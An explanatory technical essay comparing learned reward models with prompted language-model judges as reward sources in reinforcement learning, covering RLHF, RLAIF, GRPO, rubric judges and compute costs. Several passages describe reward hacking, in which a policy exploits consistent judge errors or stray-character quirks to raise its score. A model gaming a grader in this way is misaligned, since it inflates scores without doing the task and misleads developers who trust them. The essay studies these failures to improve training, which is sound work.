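# Replacing a learned reward model with a prompted judge: simplicity gained and reward hacking risked

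## How a language model is trained against a score

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a large body of writing, then usually train it on questions paired with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Neither stage teaches the model much about which of two fluent answers people would prefer, so developers commonly add reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes an answer, a separate scorer assigns the answer a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

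In mathematics and programming, a short program can often compute the score by checking the result. No such check exists for a summary, a piece of advice or a poem, so developers have usually scored these with a learned reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. A newer option is a prompted judge, a general language model that developers give written grading instructions and whose grade they use as the reward. This removes the need for a dataset of choices and a separate training stage. Researchers disagree about the drawbacks, because a model in training can learn to exploit the mistakes of whatever grades it.

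### Learning from scored answers

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt $x$, it produces an answer $y$ one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. It draws each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can give different answers. An answer sampled this way during training is called a rollout. The scorer takes the finished rollout and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) follows the common practice of setting the reward to zero at every token before the last, so the whole answer receives one score, however long it is.

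The training algorithm, REINFORCE, raises or lowers the log-probability of every token in the rollout in proportion to the reward minus a baseline, which is an estimate of the reward the policy ordinarily receives on that prompt. Answers that score above the baseline become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. The update does not record why an answer scored well, so it reinforces length and a confident tone if those raised the score, just as it would reinforce accuracy.

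Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, which is the usual reason for training a model against a score instead of writing more good answers for it to copy (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). For example, most people can say which of two summaries they prefer far more easily than they can write an excellent one.

### RLHF: a reward model built from human preferences

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this in three stages.

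1. Developers fine-tune the model on human demonstrations. A frozen copy of the result serves later as the reference model.
2. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to each prompt, typically four to nine, and human labellers rank them. A ranking of nine answers breaks down into 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Developers fit the reward model to these pairs.
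3. The policy trains by reinforcement learning against the reward model's output.

The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra network on top that turns its last layer into a number. The labellers supplied choices and no numbers, so stage 2 needs a rule that connects the two. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, provides it:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

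Equal rewards mean a 50% chance that a labeller picks either answer. A gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training then looks for the reward function that makes the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

averaged over the pairs. When the reward model puts the preferred answer 2 points ahead, that pair adds 0.13 to the loss. When it has the two the wrong way round by the same margin, the pair adds 2.13.

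This formula uses only the differences between rewards, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself, and adding a constant to every reward for a given prompt doesn't change the loss. Wang and colleagues point out a limitation of this loss, which is that it treats slight and overwhelming preferences alike. In their account, the standard setup keeps four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that estimates the baseline.

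### RLAIF: a reward model built from a model's preferences

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human labellers with a language model. Anthropic's researchers introduced the idea in 2022, using a mixture of human and AI preferences. Lee and colleagues at Google used only AI preferences and left the rest of the pipeline unchanged, which they call canonical RLAIF.

The labeller is an off-the-shelf model that has not been trained for the task. Its prompt describes the task, shows a text and two candidate answers, and ends with a phrase such as "Preferred Response=". The next token should then be "1" or "2", and the software reads the probability of each, perhaps 0.6 and 0.4, instead of having the model generate a choice. Because language models tend to favour answers in a particular position, the software repeats the query with the answers in the opposite order and averages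 the two results. After a swap, the largest labeller in the study chose the same position again in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%.

The reward model can learn directly from a 0.6/0.4 label, which carries more information than a bare choice. Training on that label moves the gap between the two rewards towards about 0.41, where the Bradley-Terry model gives a probability of 60%. Lee and colleagues describe this as a form of distillation, in which a small reward model learns to reproduce the preferences of a larger labeller. The large model labels each pair before reinforcement learning begins and is not used after that, so even a labeller that is very expensive to run may be practical.

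### Direct RLAIF: the judge's score as the reward

A language model that can label pairs for a reward model can also score rollouts itself, as it does in direct RLAIF. Developers write a grading prompt, the policy produces a rollout, the language model scores it as the judge, and the score goes directly into the policy update. This needs no preference dataset or reward model. In tests by Lee and colleagues, direct RLAIF did as well as canonical RLAIF or better.

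Part of their motive was a problem they call staleness. A reward model learns from answers that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning started. As training changes how the policy writes, the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its training data. Developers can periodically collect fresh preferences and train a new reward model, but this takes time. A general-purpose judge never depended on the early policy's answers, though its weights and instructions do stay fixed throughout training.

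The prompted judge also adds to the compute that training needs. It has to run on every rollout, and a judge large enough to trust may use much more compute per answer than a small reward model.

Getting a usable number out of the judge takes a little care. In the summarisation task the grading prompt tells the judge that it is an expert rater and asks for a score from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect). Then come the original post, the summary, and the word "SCORE:". The obvious method would be to let the judge write a number and use that. Lee and colleagues instead take the probability the judge gives to each of the ten possible scores, normalise these so that they sum to one, and compute the weighted sum

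$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

Suppose the judge puts probability 0.2 on a score of 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.3 on 8. Then

$$s = 0.2 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 7 + 0.3 \times 8 = 7.1$$

The last step rescales the score to lie between −1 and 1. The simplest map that sends 1 to −1 and 10 to 1 is linear, and it gives

$$r = \frac{2(7.1 - 1)}{9} - 1 \approx 0.36$$

The weighted sum keeps distinctions that a written score would lose. Suppose a second summary has probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 on the same three scores. The most likely score is again 7, so a judge that wrote down only its most likely score would give both summaries a 7. The weighted sum gives the second summary 7.3, or 0.40 after rescaling, so the policy can learn from the difference between the two.

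### Holding the policy near its starting point

Training on the score alone would let the policy drift anywhere the scorer happened to reward. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over answers the policy now writes. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start contributes $\log 10$, about 2.3, and one whose probability hasn't changed contributes nothing. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the starting model.

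Lee and colleagues use a slight variant that weights the reward by $1-\beta$ and the penalty by $\beta$, with $\beta = 0.05$. With these weights, a summary with a reward of 0.36 that has become ten times as likely scores $0.95 \times 0.36 - 0.05 \times 2.3$, or about 0.23. Further increases in its probability raise the penalty, while its reward stays at 0.36.

The penalty becomes very large when the policy produces text to which the reference model assigns almost no probability, which helps keep out gibberish that happens to score well. However, the penalty measures only distance from the reference model, so it penalizes a real improvement as much as an equally large step in a bad direction. Developers also treat the penalty as optional. Wang and colleagues list recent recipes that omit it, including those for OLMo 3 and Magistral, though both are for training on answers with checkable results.

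### GRPO: grading on a curve

The update described earlier needs a baseline. In the older standard algorithm, PPO, a separate value model learns to predict it, and that model can be as large as the policy. GRPO, which Wang and colleagues credit to a 2024 paper by Shao and colleagues, gets rid of the value model. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, often about eight, and the scorer scores them all. The algorithm then computes each answer's advantage from the group's own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

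$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Every token in answer $i$ gets the same advantage. With four answers scored 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.0, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. The best answer gets an advantage of +1.41 and the worst gets −1.41. The middle two get zero, so they affect the update only through any KL penalty, which GRPO applies as a separate term.

A judge's errors harm the policy only when they favour some answers over others in the same group, because subtracting the mean removes any error that is the same for every answer. Dividing by $\sigma$ magnifies small errors when scores are close together. Scores of 0.22, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.18 produce exactly the same advantages as the scores above, although the gaps are a tenth of the size and could be noise. Murphy describes variants of the algorithm that drop the division because it can make training unstable on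 very easy and very hard prompts. If every answer in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group, which is another reason to use a weighted score rather than a whole number.

### Kinds of judging

Prompted judges were used for evaluation before they were used as a source of reward. *Many Voices, One Reward*, a 2026 paper on generating grading criteria, traces the practice to benchmarks such as MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scored or compared chatbot answers. It also notes that the AlpacaFarm project then used such judgements in place of human feedback when simulating RLHF. Judging setups vary in how many answers the judge sees at once and what other material it is given.

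In pointwise judging, the judge scores each answer alone, as in direct RLAIF. This gives a reward immediately, but the judge needs an absolute standard. *Open Rubric System* (2026) objects that such scores depend on the judge's prior sense of what a good answer is and may not be comparable across prompts. The second problem matters less with GRPO, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. This suits collecting preferences for a reward model. To use the comparisons as a reward, developers have to turn them into a number for each answer, such as the share of its group that it beats. Scoring eight rollouts pointwise takes eight calls to the judge, while comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if each pair runs in both orders to cancel position bias.

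Reference-based judging adds a known good answer to the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for factual tasks where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. It also helps when a right answer can take many forms. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) looked at 168 cases in which a rule-based checker and the language model o3 disagreed about whether a mathematical expression matched the reference answer. Human labels matched o3's verdict in 94% of them. Matching expressions is a much narrower task than judging whether an essay is good.

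Rubric-based judging replaces one overall impression with a list of criteria. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a question's rubric as a set of pairs $(c_j, w_j)$, where $c_j$ is a criterion in plain language and $w_j$ is its weight. The judge decides whether the answer satisfies each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into one reward. For example, the rubric for a medical question might give weight 5 to naming the right drug, 3 to warning about an interaction and 2 to advising a follow-up visit. Under a simple weighted average, an answer that names the drug and advises the visit but omits the warning earns 7 out of 10, and anyone reading the verdicts can see that it lost 3 points for the missing warning.

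These options can be combined freely. The judge in *RealMath-Eval* (2026) grades a single student's solution against both a reference answer and a rubric, with partial credit. *Open Rubric System* applies its criteria one at a time to pairs of answers. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) uses several judges inside GRPO and builds a soft score from each judge's token probabilities, so that confident judges count for more. It excludes any rollout on which the judges disagree strongly from the update.

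### Trained judges

Developers train a learned reward model on preference data, and it outputs a number with no text. A prompted judge has had no training as a grader, and a developer can change its standards by editing its prompt. A trained judge falls between the two: it is a language model that developers fine-tune to give judgements. Like a prompted judge, it can read instructions and write out its reasons, but it needs its own training data and training run.

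Murphy describes one family, generative reward models, which return a written chain of thought along with the score. Aggarwal and colleagues first use reinforcement learning on judgements with checkable answers to teach a language model to reason about and compare solutions, then use its comparisons as the reward for a separate policy. Prompting alone can also make a judge write out its reasons before scoring, as Lee and colleagues did with their untrained labeller. The term "reasoning judge" covers both the trained and the untrained kind. Training changes where the grading standard is held. *Open Rubric System* points out that the standards of trained judges usually become implicit in the model's behaviour, where nobody can read or edit them as they could a rubric.

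### Proxy and gold reward

The score that training pushes up is a proxy reward, whichever scorer produces it, because it stands in for the quality people actually want. Researchers check the proxy against a gold reward, a measure of true quality that the policy never trains on. The gold reward is often itself a substitute, such as ratings from human evaluators or a separate scorer. In a 2022 study of RLHF, for instance, Anthropic's researchers split their preference data in half, trained the policy against a reward model fitted to one half, and checked the policy with a reward model fitted to the other.

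Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward is still rising while the gold reward falls. Reward hacking is behaviour in which the policy raises the proxy reward by exploiting the scorer's errors rather than by doing the task better. It can occur before over-optimisation, because a policy can learn to exploit a few errors while its answers are still improving overall. The proxy reward rises in both cases, so the proxy reward alone is not enough to tell them apart.

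## The case for scoring answers with a prompted judge

Learned reward models and prompted judges, like all scorers, only approximate quality. The main reason to switch to a judge is that it takes much less work. It needs no preference data or training run, and anyone on the team can read and change its standards in the prompt. Some experimental evidence also suggests that policies trained with a judge turn out at least as well as those trained with a reward model.

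### What disappears with the reward model

Preference labelling is the largest piece of work that a prompted judge removes. To train reward models, Lee and colleagues had 92,000 comparisons between summaries for summarisation, and more than 40,000 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness in dialogue. When they tried direct RLAIF on the helpfulness task, they replaced the helpfulness comparisons with a three-sentence prompt. In it, they told the judge that it was an expert rater of assistant responses, asked for a score from 1 to 10, and defined 1 as useless and dishonest and 10 as perfectly helpful and honest. The policy still needed conversations to respond to, but nobody had to compare the responses.

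Using a prompted judge also removes the need to train a reward model and make the decisions that training involves. Lee and colleagues had to choose a starting checkpoint for each of their reward models, then train it until accuracy stopped improving, which took two or three passes through the data. For summarisation, the better starting checkpoint depended on whether the labels came from humans or an AI.

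Developers then have to validate the reward model, usually by measuring how often it agrees with human choices on pairs held back from training. This agreement turned out to be a weak guide to how useful the reward model would be. One summarisation reward model agreed with the held-out choices 77.9% of the time and another 74.2%. When Lee and colleagues trained a policy against each, human evaluators preferred the policy from the less accurate reward model in 59% of comparisons. Developers still have to check whether a prompted judge's grades match human opinion, but they need only a test set for this and no training set. Lee and colleagues compared their labelling prompts on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs per task.

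Finally, if the judge runs on somebody else's servers, the training machines no longer need memory for a reward model.

### Staleness

A developer could accept all this work if it had to happen only once, but it has to be repeated because training soon changes the policy that the reward model's data describes. In the summarisation experiments, the supervised policy wrote summaries of 132 characters on average, and the policy trained by canonical RLAIF wrote summaries of 164, about a quarter longer. Changes in phrasing and structure are harder to measure but matter in the same way.

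Each time developers retrain the reward model on fresh answers, they repeat the labelling, training and validation. A prompted judge lets them avoid this work, since there is no particular reason to expect the judge to become less accurate as the policy's answers move away from its early ones.

A judge trained on a broad range of text may still grade badly when a policy produces something unusual, and it will keep making the same mistake as long as its weights and instructions stay fixed.

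*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives some indirect evidence that fresh feedback helps. A policy trained on a fixed dataset by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, beat the reference summaries 67% of the time and the reference answers on a helpfulness task 81% of the time. When a language model instead labelled pairs newly sampled from the policy during training, those figures rose to 78% and 90%. GPT-4-Turbo chose the winners, though, and the helpfulness answers grew from 274 characters to 654, so some of the gain may come from a preference for longer answers.

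### Standards in plain language

A learned reward model gets its grading standard from thousands of individual choices. If developers decide that summaries should put accuracy ahead of coverage, they have to find or collect comparisons that reflect that priority and retrain the model. With a prompted judge, they rewrite a sentence in the prompt, and the judge scores the next batch of rollouts by the new standard. The old prompt stays on file, so a colleague can see exactly what changed.

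Lee and colleagues tested how much the prompt's wording matters when a language model labels pairs of summaries. With a basic prompt that only asked which summary was better, the labels matched human choices 76.1% of the time. Agreement rose to 77.4% with a longer prompt that defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and to 78.0% when the prompt also asked the model to reason before choosing. Small gains like these can matter after training. The two policies in the 59% comparison above came from labels that differed by 1.9 points in agreement, and the better labels produced the better policy, though Lee and colleagues caution that this is a single pair of policies.

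Edits to the prompt can also make a judge worse in ways that are hard to predict. Adding eight worked examples to the longer prompt cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. So although a judge's instructions are quick to change, developers still need to measure the effect.

The judge itself is just as easy to replace, because a developer can send the same prompt to a better general model when one comes out. In the pairwise labelling test on summaries, agreement with human choices rose from 62.7% for the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 to 73.8% for a larger version and 78.0% for the largest. The pattern was much the same when He et al. asked models for scores. They tested a larger and a smaller model from each of four families on up to three tasks, and the larger one agreed more with human preferences in ten of the eleven comparisons. In the exception, the difference was 0.03 points. A better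 labeller can improve a learned reward model too, but only after the developer relabels the data and retrains the reward model.

A general model used as a judge can behave in ways that are unwanted in a grader. For example, it can refuse to grade, which a reward model that outputs only a number can't do. He et al. could not report harmlessness results for Llama-3 because its safety training led it to return too many invalid judgements on that material.

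### The direct comparison by Lee and colleagues

The best evidence that a prompted judge can match or beat a reward model is an experiment by Lee and colleagues that changed only how the training reward was produced. The policy started as PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model in its family, fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts. An instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS supplied the feedback. In one arm, this feedback model labelled pairs of summaries, and a reward model learned from the labels. In the other, it scored each rollout directly from 1 to 10. Human evaluators then ranked summaries from the different policies.

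The trained policies wrote longer summaries, which people may prefer for their length alone. Lee and colleagues therefore also estimated each win rate for summaries of equal length. They fitted a curve that predicts the evaluators' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then read off its value where the lengths match. For comparison, the table includes their policies trained on human labels and on labels from PaLM 2 L, the largest model.

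| Comparison on summaries | Win rate of the first policy | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Direct RLAIF, XS judge, against supervised | 74% | 65% |
| Canonical RLAIF, XS labeller, against supervised | 68% | 59% |
| Direct RLAIF against canonical RLAIF, both XS | 60% | 56% |
| Canonical RLAIF, L labeller, against supervised | 71% | 59% |
| RLHF against supervised | 73% | 61% |

The gap between 74% and 68% is statistically significant, and so is the 60% result when evaluators saw the two policies' summaries side by side. So a small judge used directly did better than the same model distilled into a reward model. It also scored slightly above canonical RLAIF with a much larger labeller, and above RLHF, but this evidence is weaker because Lee and colleagues report no side-by-side test between direct RLAIF and either of those. RLHF's length-adjusted win rate over the supervised policy was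 also 61% in one of their human evaluations and 67% in another. Direct RLAIF's 65% falls between the two, so it is reasonable to call direct RLAIF level with RLHF on this task, but hard to claim it is better.

On helpful dialogue, evaluators preferred direct RLAIF to the supervised baseline 66% of the time, compared with 63% for canonical RLAIF with the large labeller and 64% for RLHF. The judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, so the model improved by training on its own grades. This fits the idea that checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

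Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons why the direct method did better on summaries. Distillation into a reward model may lose some of the judge's knowledge, and the reward model may go stale during training. The experiment can't separate these effects. A third arm that regularly retrained the reward model on fresh summaries labelled by the judge would have shown how much of the gap staleness explains.

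A third possible reason is that the two arms asked the model different things. In the canonical arm it compared two summaries, and in the direct arm it graded one. PaLM 2 XS had the strongest position bias of the labellers in the study, and a model that sees one summary at a time has no position to favour. The results of He and colleagues are consistent with this. They tested ten models in 28 combinations of model and task, and in every combination scores matched human preferences better than pairwise choices did. Some of the margins were tiny, but on harmlessness GPT-4 reached 79% with scores and 56% with pairwise choices. So part of the advantage of direct RLAIF may come from asking for a score, and developers could get that part while keeping a reward model by training it on the judge's scores.

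### How a weak judge can train a good policy

The judge in these experiments was weak by the usual measure, agreement with human preferences. Models of its size agreed with human choices between summaries only 62.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Human labellers agreed with one another on 73% to 77% of the same kind of comparison. The 62.7% figure comes from pairwise labelling, so it may understate how well the judge scores single summaries, but a model this small is unlikely to be a very accurate grader.

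A prompted judge that often makes mistakes can still work because training averages over many judgements. Suppose a judge prefers the better of two answers 62.7% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated. Over 128 verdicts, the size of one training batch in these experiments, the majority would favour the better kind of answer more than 99% of the time. A policy update adds up evidence in a way similar to a vote, so unrelated mistakes mostly cancel out.

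The claim that a prompted judge is good enough depends heavily on the assumption that its errors average out. If, for instance, a judge consistently overrates summaries that end with a question, averaging will not remove the error, and the policy will learn to end with questions. An agreement rate of 62.7% is compatible with both random and consistent errors.

### Whether the runs would have shown over-optimisation

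A policy needs time to find and exploit consistent errors, so the length of training matters. Lee and colleagues' training run was fairly long, at eight passes over the prompts. The summarisation set has about 117,000 posts, so one summary per post in each pass would give about 935,000 rollouts, or 7,300 updates.

Even so, we can't tell from these results whether over-optimisation occurred. Lee and colleagues picked four checkpoints of each policy that scored highly on validation prompts, rather than simply taking the last one. They then had an off-the-shelf language model compare the checkpoints' answers with the supervised policy's, and read about a dozen examples themselves. The checkpoint that did best on both counts went to the human evaluators. This is sensible, but it would tend to exclude any checkpoint whose answers had visibly got worse. They also published no curve of human preference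 against reward during training, which would show any decline. The 74% figure shows that a prompted judge can produce a good policy if someone chooses which checkpoint to use.

The researchers noticed that summaries from the RLHF and RLAIF policies often ended in stray full stops or spaces, possibly because of reward hacking, and removed these before the human evaluation. They report the stray characters in policies trained against learned reward models and do not say whether direct RLAIF also produced them.

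### The "10x" saving is a saving on labels

Lee and colleagues estimate that AI feedback is over ten times cheaper than human feedback. Their estimate covers only the price of labelling one pair of summaries, but other writers sometimes apply it to the whole method, as when He and colleagues describe the cost of RLAIF as ten times lower. An AI label took two calls to GPT-4, one for each order of the pair, with about 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens per call, and cost about $0.06 at the prices of the time. A human label cost $0.67, based on 304 words of reading at Google Cloud's rate of roughly $0.11 per 50 words. Labelling all 92,000 pairs would therefore cost about $5,500 with the model and $62,000 with people.

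Both of those totals are for data to train a reward model, so they don't show whether using a judge instead would be cheaper. Direct RLAIF avoids the labelling, whether human or AI, and the engineering work that follows, but it needs a judge call for each rollout. On the figures above, that is about 935,000 calls during training, compared with 184,000 to label every pair in both orders. Lee and colleagues chose their smallest model as the direct judge to reduce compute. A developer with a large labelling budget and little engineering time might gain a lot from direct RLAIF, but one who already has good preference data might save nothing.

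### A rubric for every question

A three-sentence prompt can describe a helpful answer in general, but it can't list what a good answer to a particular medical question should contain. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the data company Scale AI, gives the judge a separate rubric for each question. The judge is OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, prompted without further training. The paper argues that learned reward models tend to overfit to superficial features, such as length, formatting and the biases of particular annotators, and need large numbers of comparisons.

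The policy in their experiments is Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. It is trained with GRPO on about 20,000 prompts in medicine and a similar number in science, and writes 16 answers to each prompt. A stronger language model writes the rubrics in advance, using reference answers, and marks each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

One of the questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe metabolic acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full requirement of 780 milliequivalents but recommends giving only about 150 at first, because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria. Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways to turn such a list into a reward. The explicit method is a weighted average of separate verdicts, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7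 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. The weights for this question total 5.3. Suppose an answer does the calculation properly, shows its steps, uses the patient's data and interprets the base deficit, but then recommends the full dose at once. It fails the criteria on safe dosing, partial correction and overcorrection, and its reward is

$$r = \frac{1.0 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.3}{5.3} \approx 0.51$$

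Half the available reward seems too much for advice that could injure the patient. In the implicit method, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10, so a dangerous recommendation can outweigh everything else in the answer. This method had better results overall, and Gunjal and colleagues say fixed weighted sums can be brittle. However, its final score is harder to trace back to individual criteria.

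The main baseline is the same judge with no rubric, which scores each answer from 1 to 10. The best rubric method's relative gains over this baseline were up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The HealthBench result needs some caution because gpt-4o-mini also graded the evaluation, so a policy that had learned what that model scores highly would do well even if its answers were no better. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because its questions have correct answers.

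A further experiment on HealthBench helps show where the improvement comes from. Gunjal and colleagues trained the policy on some of the benchmark's questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the judge received | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
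| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the plain judge a reference answer accounts for almost eight of the twelve points between the first row and the last. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better than the judge with a reference answer, but the gap is only 0.3 points. Much of the benefit seems to come from telling the judge what a correct answer contains, in whatever form. Rubrics written by people and by a model gave similar results, which suggests that developers can automate the writing where good reference answers exist.

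Rubrics also made the choice of judge matter less. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with judges of different sizes, and the policies' scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.254 without rubrics and from 0.250 to 0.279 with them. Rubrics raised the score most when the judge had seven billion parameters. This makes a small judge more practical, but a developer with good rubrics also gains less from upgrading to a better judge.

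None of the main baselines trains against a learned reward model, so the results are good evidence about how to prompt a judge but do not settle whether a prompted judge beats a reward model on these tasks. The method also gives up some of the simplicity that made prompted judges attractive, because each question needs its own rubric. Gunjal and colleagues tried a single generic rubric for all questions, but it did worse because it missed what particular questions required. The medical dataset alone contains about 155,000 criteria written by a model. People can read any of them, but changing the objective across the dataset would mean generating them again.

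### Who trains this way

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind expect developers to use current models to provide the reward for the next generation, while people write the rules for judging and audit the results. They point out that a program can check whether code passes its tests but not whether the code is easy to maintain, and that almost every task has some element a program can't check. Human grading is too slow when a single attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens. They are forecasting what the field will do, not describing how Google trains its Gemini models. In every setup they tried, however, a policy trained directly on a judge's scores learned to exploit the judge.

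Rubric rewards have also spread to tasks that programs can check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining automatic checks on closed problems with rubric scores on open-ended questions gave better results than either alone. Other researchers use rubrics in mathematics to penalise faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

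The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of large models, uses language models as judges. Moonshot used automatic checks wherever it could. For creative writing and open-ended questions, it had the model compare pairs of its own answers against rubrics. Some rubrics set out the values the company wants its assistant to have, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of instruction. Moonshot says it used the model as a judge to extend reinforcement learning to tasks where quality is subjective.

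Moonshot's judge follows readable written rubrics, as a prompted judge does, but it is also trained on preference data. Before reinforcement learning began, Moonshot taught the model to judge by fine-tuning it on a mixture of public and in-house preference data, and it kept updating the judge during training. Moonshot also trained a separate judge to detect factual claims that the provided material doesn't support, and used that judge as a reward model.

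The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) extends the approach from chat to coding agents, search agents and agents that produce documents and other artefacts. Moonshot calls the graders generative reward models and uses them to assess qualities that are hard to capture in a rule, such as helpfulness, level of detail and visual appeal. It gives them several alternative rubrics for different contexts, to reduce reward hacking and avoid overfitting to a single idea of quality. Moonshot describes the rubrics but does not say whether the graders received any training of their own. For synthetic visual puzzles, it used the existing Kimi K2 model to check answers, which is closer to prompting an off-the-shelf general model to grade.

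## The case for keeping a trained scorer

Moonshot had a capable general model and still fine-tuned it on preference data before relying on it as a judge. The case for keeping a trained scorer, whether a learned reward model or a trained judge, is partly that prompting moves the complexity instead of removing it. Inference costs replace labelling costs, and someone still has to fit the judge to human opinion by wording the prompt. A trained scorer may also produce a better policy.

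### Counting judge calls

A prompted judge has to grade every rollout of every run, whereas the labeller that produces a reward model's training data finishes before reinforcement learning starts.

A short run of 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and one group of eight answers per prompt, produces 9,600 groups. The number of judge calls depends on how the judge scores each group.

| How the judge scores a group of eight | Calls per group | Calls over the run |
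|---|---|---|
| Each answer alone | 8 | 76,800 |
| Each answer against one "pivot" answer, in both orders | 14 | 134,400 |
| Every pair once | 28 | 268,800 |
| Every pair in both orders | 56 | 537,600 |

*RLLM*, a Meta study by Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, describes a pivot method that picks one of eight answers at random and compares the other seven with it. Doubling the size of the group therefore roughly doubles the number of calls, whereas comparing every pair would roughly quadruple it.

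If the judge writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each verdict, scoring each answer individually produces about 77 million tokens over the run, and comparing every pair once produces 269 million. The judge also has to finish before the policy can update, so it needs its own hardware, and a reasoning judge can use as many GPU nodes as training the policy.

Reward models don't always need fewer calls. Labelling the summarisation data in Lee and colleagues' experiments took 184,000 calls. One 300-step run with pointwise scoring takes well under half of that, so direct scoring would need more calls only once a developer started a third run. Reward models save calls on long runs and on projects with many runs, because the same labels serve all of them.

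### What cheaper judging gives up

One could reply that inference keeps getting cheaper and that a judge can write less. *JudgeLM* (2023), a study of fine-tuned judges, gives timings for 5,000 pairs of answers on eight A100 GPUs. A judge with seven billion parameters took 50 minutes when it wrote out its reasons and 3 minutes when it gave only scores. At those rates, the 268,800 comparisons in the table would take about 45 hours with reasons and 2.7 hours without. Long mathematical solutions would take longer, but leaving out the reasons clearly saves a lot of time.

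Reducing the computation a judge uses can make its grades worse. JudgeLM can skip its reasons because it gives the scores first, but judges tend to grade better when they reason before scoring. Developers can also save calls by scoring answers one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs, though the evidence on this is mixed. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) tested judges in place of reward models for picking the best of several answers, and found that pairwise comparison showed promise in some domains while single scores did much worse.

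Whitehouse and colleagues found something similar when they trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests, with an untrained copy of itself as the judge. On the hard prompts of the Arena-Hard chat benchmark, the model won 6.4% of comparisons before this training. It won 5.3% after training on single scores, 8.5% after training on pairs and 10.1% after training on groups of three. Training on single scores, which needs the least computation, therefore gave no measurable gain on these prompts, although it did help on creative writing.

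He et al., by contrast, found that single scores matched human preferences better than pairwise choices. The models and tasks differ too much to say which result is more typical. A developer who budgets for 76,800 calls may need several times as many.

The rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues tested would let a developer use a smaller judge, but they shift the work to writing a rubric for every question.

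### Judges trained on the policy's own answers

RLLM stands for reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model. The work also forms part of the 2026 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues, and it gives a direct comparison of prompted and trained judges as sources of reward. Whitehouse and colleagues trained their main judge in three steps:

1. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems.
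2. A larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each answer correct or incorrect. Balancing the two kinds left 18,774 examples.
3. Qwen3-32B learned to grade these examples by reinforcement learning. It read a problem and one answer, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict of 1 or 0, and it earned a reward of 1 when the verdict matched the label.

This judge then stayed fixed while it scored the policy on 3,000 problems whose answers a rule-based checker cannot reliably confirm, such as complicated expressions. No judge or reward model in this comparison saw a reference answer. The tests were five sets of competition problems and one set of physics problems, a subject absent from the policy's training.

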